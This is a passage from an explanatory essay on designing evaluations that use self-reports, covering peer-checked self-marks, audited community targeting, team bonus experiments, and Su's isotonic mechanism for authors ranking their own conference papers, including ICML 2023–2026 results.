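| 0.6 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Without self-reports, the evaluator does best by rewarding only a high signal. The expected payoff is

(−0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.057

Now suppose each candidate chooses in advance whether a high or a low signal will earn the reward. Candidates worth 0.9 choose high and those worth 0.6 choose low. Candidates worth 0.1 have a 50 per cent chance either way. The payoff rises to

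(−0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.083

An evaluator who knew everyone's value would get 0.167, so the choice recovers about a quarter of what the evaluator loses by not knowing.

A more natural case is a university that values both research and teaching. Silva shows that it can let a lecturer choose to be judged on publications, on teaching evaluations or on a combination of the two. Lecturers who are good at only research or only teaching choose to be judged on that, and those who are good at both choose the combination. The lecturer reports his strengths through this choice, and the university uses the evidence to decide whether he gets tenure.

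This design deals with strategic bias, because a bad candidate gains nothing by choosing one test over another, but it doesn't correct sincere errors. If all the candidates worth 0.6 thought they were worth 0.9, they would choose the high signal and the payoff would fall back to 0.057. The best candidates would do more damage by underestimating themselves. If more than a quarter of those worth 0.9 chose the low signal by mistake, the evaluator would do worse than without self-reports.

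The usual objection to self-reports in business is that employees exaggerate. Silva attributes this to a bad question: firms ask people whether they did a good job and reward those who say yes. People have less reason to exaggerate when they are asked to choose between tests instead.

The reply depends on the firm keeping its promise. If the candidates worth 0.1 all chose the high signal, everyone who chose the low signal would be worth 0.6. The firm would then want to reward them whatever their signal turned out to be. If candidates expected this, they would all choose the low signal, and their choice would reveal nothing.

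Candidates may also know who is competent to judge them. An author often knows which of two referees understands his subject, while the journal's editor does not. Silva finds that the editor can do best by letting the author choose the referee, provided that even the worst author is at least as likely to be accepted by the expert as by the other referee. Otherwise, authors of bad papers would prefer the referee who can't recognize a bad paper.

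### Checking self-marks against peers' marks

A designer can also let a self-mark count only when it is close to other people's marks. *Discouraged by Peer Excellence* (Rogers and Feller, 2016) describes an online course in which students marked their own essays and at least three essays by classmates. A student's grade was the median of the classmates' marks, or the self-mark if that was higher and within 5 per cent of the median.

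Suppose classmates' marks have a median of 80 out of 100. A student who gives herself 84 gets 84, but one who gives herself 95 gets 80, because 95 is too far from the median. The rule therefore limits the effect of both strategic and sincere inflation to 5 per cent. But it doesn't make honesty the best choice, because a student who knew that the median would be 80 should give herself 84 whatever she thought of her essay. If she thought that every median from 70 to 90 was equally likely, her best self-mark would be about 90, although this would gain her less than half a point on average.

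The main objection is that the rule rewards students for predicting their classmates' marks, and ignores a self-mark when it differs most from those marks. If Dev's colleagues each gave him 20 points, he could gain one point by writing 21 but nothing by honestly claiming 30. A teacher could reply that self-marks are meant to make students reflect on their work, which was Johnston and Miles's reason for keeping self-ratings. Rogers and Feller used the course to study something else and did not test whether the rule made students reflect.

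A designer can instead use disagreements between self-reports and peers' reports to decide which claims to check. In 2002 the economist Ashok Rai published such a scheme for governments that want to give money to the poor but cannot afford to investigate everyone. In the version that Olckers and Walsh describe, two neighbours each report whether they are poor and whether the other is. If one claims to be poor and the other says he is rich, the government can audit the claim and punish whoever lied.

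Suppose the grant is $100 and the fine for a false claim is $300. If a rich household expects its neighbour to report honestly, it expects to lose money by claiming the grant as long as the government audits more than a quarter of disagreements. If everyone knows the truth and reports it, no disagreements arise and the government doesn't have to audit anyone.

Two rich neighbours could agree to describe each other as poor. In *Targeting the Poor Using Community Information*, Rai deals with this by giving each community a fixed budget, so that false claims cannot bring the community as a whole more money. He finds that the scheme is then immune to collusion. Without a fixed budget, or without audits that can verify the reports, asking the community doesn't help the government.

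Rai's scheme is meant to deter strategic lies, but its main weakness is that honest people can disagree. If neighbours misjudge one household in ten, a village of 100 honest households will produce about ten disagreements, and fining people for them would punish mistakes that the fine cannot prevent. As a possible remedy, Olckers and Walsh describe testing whether a participant's reports improve his own position by more than chance would explain. This makes the designer less likely to punish honest mistakes, but it requires enough reports to reveal a pattern.

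An audit also needs a fact to check. Ana's team could use the building's entry records to check Dev's claim that he worked at night, but not his claim that he did 30 per cent of the work.

### Reporting to a manager

Many firms let a manager decide how far to believe what people say about themselves. Arnold, Hannan and Tafkov (2018), in *Team Member Subjective Communication in Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Teams*, tested whether this is better than hearing nothing from the team. In their experiment, a manager divided a bonus pool among team members. In some teams, members first sent the manager proposals for dividing it, which could include a share for themselves. Teams performed better when managers received these proposals, although the improvement was smaller when members' abilities differed.

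The researchers think the proposals helped managers match bonuses to contributions, which gave people more reason to work. If so, managers can get useful information from reports they know are self-serving. But each proposal covered the whole team, so the benefit may have come from what members reported about one another. Grieder and Schuhmacher's later experiment fits this explanation, since employees under a manager worked equally hard whether or not they could include themselves.

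Kleine and Kube (2015), in *Communication and Trust in Principal-Team Relationships*, isolated the effect of self-reports and found that they did harm. In each of twelve rounds, two workers each chose an effort level from 1 to 10, and a manager then decided what to pay each of them. The manager always knew their total effort. The researchers compared three conditions by the share of the maximum possible gains that each group achieved.

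| What the manager knew besides total effort | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% |
| Each worker's report of their own effort | 44% |
| Each worker's actual effort | 84% |

The reports were fairly informative, since 63 per cent were true and many of the others were only slightly wrong. Kleine and Kube think that the false ones spread distrust. If two workers make efforts of 8 and 4 and both report 8, the manager can see from the total of 12 that someone lied, but not who. Managers paid differently when the reports didn't match the total, and workers who felt underpaid reduced their effort more than in the other conditions.

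The two results may differ because of where the money came from. In Kleine and Kube's study, managers paid wages out of their own earnings, so a manager who distrusted the workers could keep the money. In a bonus pool, distrust can change how the manager divides the money but not how much the team receives.

Requiring people to justify their claims may also reduce lying. The American Accounting Association's *Strategic Bias in Team Members' Communication about Relative Contributions* summarises an experiment with 192 people in groups of four. When proposals were voluntary and needed no explanation, less able members asked for about 17 percentage points more of the bonus than their work justified. The excess was about 5 points when proposals were compulsory. Requiring a written explanation largely removed the bias, apparently by making people think more about fairness. An explanation does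 little to correct sincere bias, but it would let Dev mention the repairs.

### Asking authors to rank their own papers

A designer can ask a person who has produced several things to rank them without asking how good any of them is. Weijie Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed this for academic conferences in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021). Under his isotonic mechanism, authors rank their own papers, and the conference changes the reviewers' scores as little as possible to fit the ranking.

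The adjustment works like this:

1. List the author's papers from best to worst according to the author, with the reviewers' average score for each.
2. Find two neighbouring papers where the lower-ranked one has the higher score, and replace both scores with their average.
3. Repeat, treating papers with a shared average as one group, until no score is higher than the one above it.

Suppose papers P, Q, R and S have review scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranks them P, R, Q, S. R is ranked above Q but has a lower score, so both get their average, 5.5. The adjusted scores for P, R, Q and S are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. Of all the sets of scores that fit the ranking, this one has the smallest sum of squared changes from the review scores.

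The adjustment doesn't change the total of an author's scores, which is 22 before and after. An author who overrates all her papers equally gives the same ranking as one who overrates none, so this kind of sincere bias has no effect. But if she overrates one particular paper, that does affect the scores.

Because the total is fixed, the mechanism also would not solve Dev's problem. If his colleagues marked his design work, testing and repairs separately, he could rank the repairs first, which could move marks to them from the other two but could not raise his average.

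Su proved that honesty is the author's best choice under certain assumptions. She must know the true order of her papers, and the random errors in review scores must follow the same pattern for every paper. Her total benefit must be the sum of her benefits from each paper, and the benefit from each paper must be a convex function of its score, meaning that each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before.

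An author with convex preferences would rather have scores that are far apart, and a false ranking tends to pull them together. Suppose the reviewers correctly give one paper an 8 and another a 4. An honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged, while a false one turns both into 6. If the author values each score at its square, the honest ranking is worth 64 + 16 = 80 and the false one is worth 36 + 36 = 72.

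In a later paper with the same main title, *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2022), Su proved that if authors' preferences may be any convex function, the only questions they will always answer honestly are those built from comparisons between pairs of their papers. If the conference asked whether a paper deserved at least a 7, authors would have a reason to exaggerate. A full ranking is the most detailed information that authors will always report honestly.

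*Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (Yan, Su and Fan, 2023) shows that the honesty result also holds when authors don't compare every pair of their papers, but instead sort them into groups of fixed sizes or name only the best one. The result doesn't cover the choice of how many groups to use, so an author could avoid comparing her papers by saying that they are all equally good. The researchers suggest that conferences could require a minimum number of groups.

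### When authors gain from a false ranking

The main objection to the isotonic mechanism is that authors may not have convex preferences. An author may care a great deal about reaching a conference's acceptance threshold and very little about exceeding it. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) gives an example with three papers of quality 2, −1 and −1, submitted to a conference that accepts papers scoring at least 0. If the author ranks the papers honestly, the conference accepts only the best one. If she ranks the best paper last, the mechanism replaces each score with the average, 0, and the conference accepts all three.

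To address this, the paper that gives this example proposes reviewing an author's papers one at a time, in the order she ranks them, and making later reviews depend on how the earlier papers did. Its result that authors will rank honestly doesn't require their preferences to be convex. Su suggests that organisers could add rewards for high scores until authors' preferences are approximately convex.

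Another option is to use the ranking for decisions where a threshold matters less, such as best-paper awards. The value of a score may be convex there, with each extra point near the top of the scale worth more than the last. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (2026) finds that if each author can put forward only one paper, honesty requires only that the author prefer higher scores to lower ones, even if the value isn't convex.

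Authors can have other reasons to misreport. A professor may rank a student's paper too highly to help the student find a job, or favour a paper on which she is the first author. Wang and Shi (2025), in *From Authors to Reviewers*, add that the big conferences are held every year, so authors can try different ranking strategies and learn which work. They propose asking reviewers to rank the papers they review, which doesn't depend on authors being honest.

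### Papers with several authors

Su's original result is about an author who ranks papers that nobody else ranks. But most papers at machine-learning conferences have several authors, who may disagree about which of their papers is best. Jibang Wu and colleagues extended the mechanism to shared papers in 2023. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared this extension with simpler averaging.

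Suppose Eva wrote papers 1 and 2 with Finn and wrote paper 3 alone. Eva ranks them 1, 2, 3, but Finn thinks paper 2 is better than paper 1. The reviewers' scores are 4, 6 and 8. The table shows how three methods would adjust these scores.

| Method | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' scores | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Simple averaging | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Greedy | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Multi-owner | 4.5 | 5.5 | 8 |

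Simple averaging adjusts the scores separately for each author, then averages the results for each paper. Adjusting for Eva's ranking changes all three scores to 6, while adjusting for Finn's leaves his two papers at 4 and 6.

The greedy method starts with whoever ranks the most papers and uses only that person's ranking of those papers. It then removes them and moves on to the next author. If Eva ranks three papers and Finn ranks two of the same papers, the method ignores Finn's ranking.

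The multi-owner method first groups papers with exactly the same authors into blocks. Papers 1 and 2 form one block and paper 3 forms another. Within each block, the method adjusts the scores for each author and averages the results. It ignores Eva's opinion that paper 3 is worse than the others, because Finn did not write paper 3.

According to Su and colleagues, honesty is the best choice under the greedy and multi-owner methods if certain conditions hold, but generally not under simple averaging. The tradeoff is that the greedy and multi-owner methods ignore some of the available comparisons.

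### The experiments at ICML

Su and colleagues tested the mechanism at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 6,538 papers from 18,535 authors. Just after the submission deadline, the researchers asked authors with more than one paper to rank their own papers, and 1,342 authors ranked a total of 2,592 papers. The researchers told authors that the rankings would not affect any decisions.

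Nobody knows a paper's true quality, so the researchers picked one of its review scores at random and tested how well it predicted the average of the others. They then adjusted the chosen score using the authors' rankings and tested it again.

| Score used | Mean squared error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer's score | 2.57 | – |
| Adjusted, multi-owner | 2.07 | 19.4% |
| Adjusted, greedy | 2.02 | 21.3% |
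| Adjusted, simple averaging | 1.97 | 23.5% |

Conferences normally average three or four scores, which already removes some of the error, so the adjustment has less left to correct in practice.

Some of the reduction may also come from the averaging itself rather than from what authors know. Suppose two papers are equally good and their scores contain independent errors of the same typical size. Even if the designer ranked the papers by tossing a coin, averaging their scores whenever they contradicted that ranking would reduce the expected squared error by a quarter. The table therefore doesn't show how much information the rankings contained.

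The conference accepted 37.8 per cent of the papers that authors ranked highest among their own submissions and 26.1 per cent of those they ranked lowest. Average review scores differed only slightly, at 4.80 and 4.50 on a ten-point scale. For 42.2 per cent of authors, the lowest-ranked paper scored at least as well as the highest-ranked one. Authors had estimated the chance of this at 36.6 per cent on average, so they were slightly overconfident about their rankings.

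Authors may also know things about their papers that reviewers miss. Su and Su report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that authors' top-ranked papers received about twice as many citations over 16 months as their bottom-ranked ones. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were their authors' first choice. The rankings predicted citations better than review scores did, although authors may have done more to promote the papers they liked best.

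These results show that rankings can be informative when authors have nothing to gain by lying, but not what authors would do if the conference used the rankings to make decisions. Only 59.4 per cent of those surveyed expected to give the same ranking in that case.

Another objection is that the mechanism helps prolific authors more, because a longer ranking allows a more accurate adjustment. Only 24.3 per cent of authors at ICML 2023 submitted two or more papers. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reply in *Rejoinder* that 77 per cent of papers had at least one such author, so the mechanism could cover most papers. They also point out that a more accurate score isn't necessarily a higher one.

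The researchers also tested narrowing the gap by grouping each author's papers by topic and adjusting each group separately. For the two authors who had each ranked 17 papers, the mean squared error was 2.16 without adjustment, 1.00 with the ordinary mechanism and 1.35 with the topic groups. For authors with two papers, the figures were 2.55, 2.17 and 2.10. The overall reduction in error was still about 21 per cent.

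### From pilot studies to real decisions

After further pilot studies in 2024 and 2025, ICML put the rankings to practical use in 2026. Su and Su explain that authors could rank their papers immediately after the submission deadline, before they knew any review scores. The conference calculated adjusted scores by simple averaging and told the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, roughly how far each paper's adjusted score was from its original one. The area chairs could then recruit another reviewer or check the existing reviews.

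The area chairs did not learn whether the authors thought a paper was better or worse than its reviews suggested. In the earlier four-paper example, Q falls from 7 to 5.5 and R rises from 4 to 5.5, so both show a difference of 1.5 points. Ranking a paper highly may therefore bring it more attention but does not directly raise its score.

The 2026 policy uses the adjusted scores to decide which papers need another look, which limits the damage that a false ranking can do, whether the author is lying or mistaken. But the original proof of honesty doesn't apply to this use, because it covers authors who benefit directly from higher adjusted scores. The policy also uses simple averaging, which does not generally make honesty the best choice even when authors benefit directly.

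Su and colleagues acknowledge that authors may behave differently once rankings have consequences, and that authors who don't understand why honesty is in their interest may still lie. They argue that flagging papers for attention creates weaker and less predictable incentives than using adjusted scores to accept papers. They recommend starting with such low-stakes uses and introducing them at random or in stages, so that researchers can observe how authors respond. In May 2026, they wrote that a randomised experiment on the effect of ranking length was under way at ICML 2026, and that they expected to report the findings later that year.
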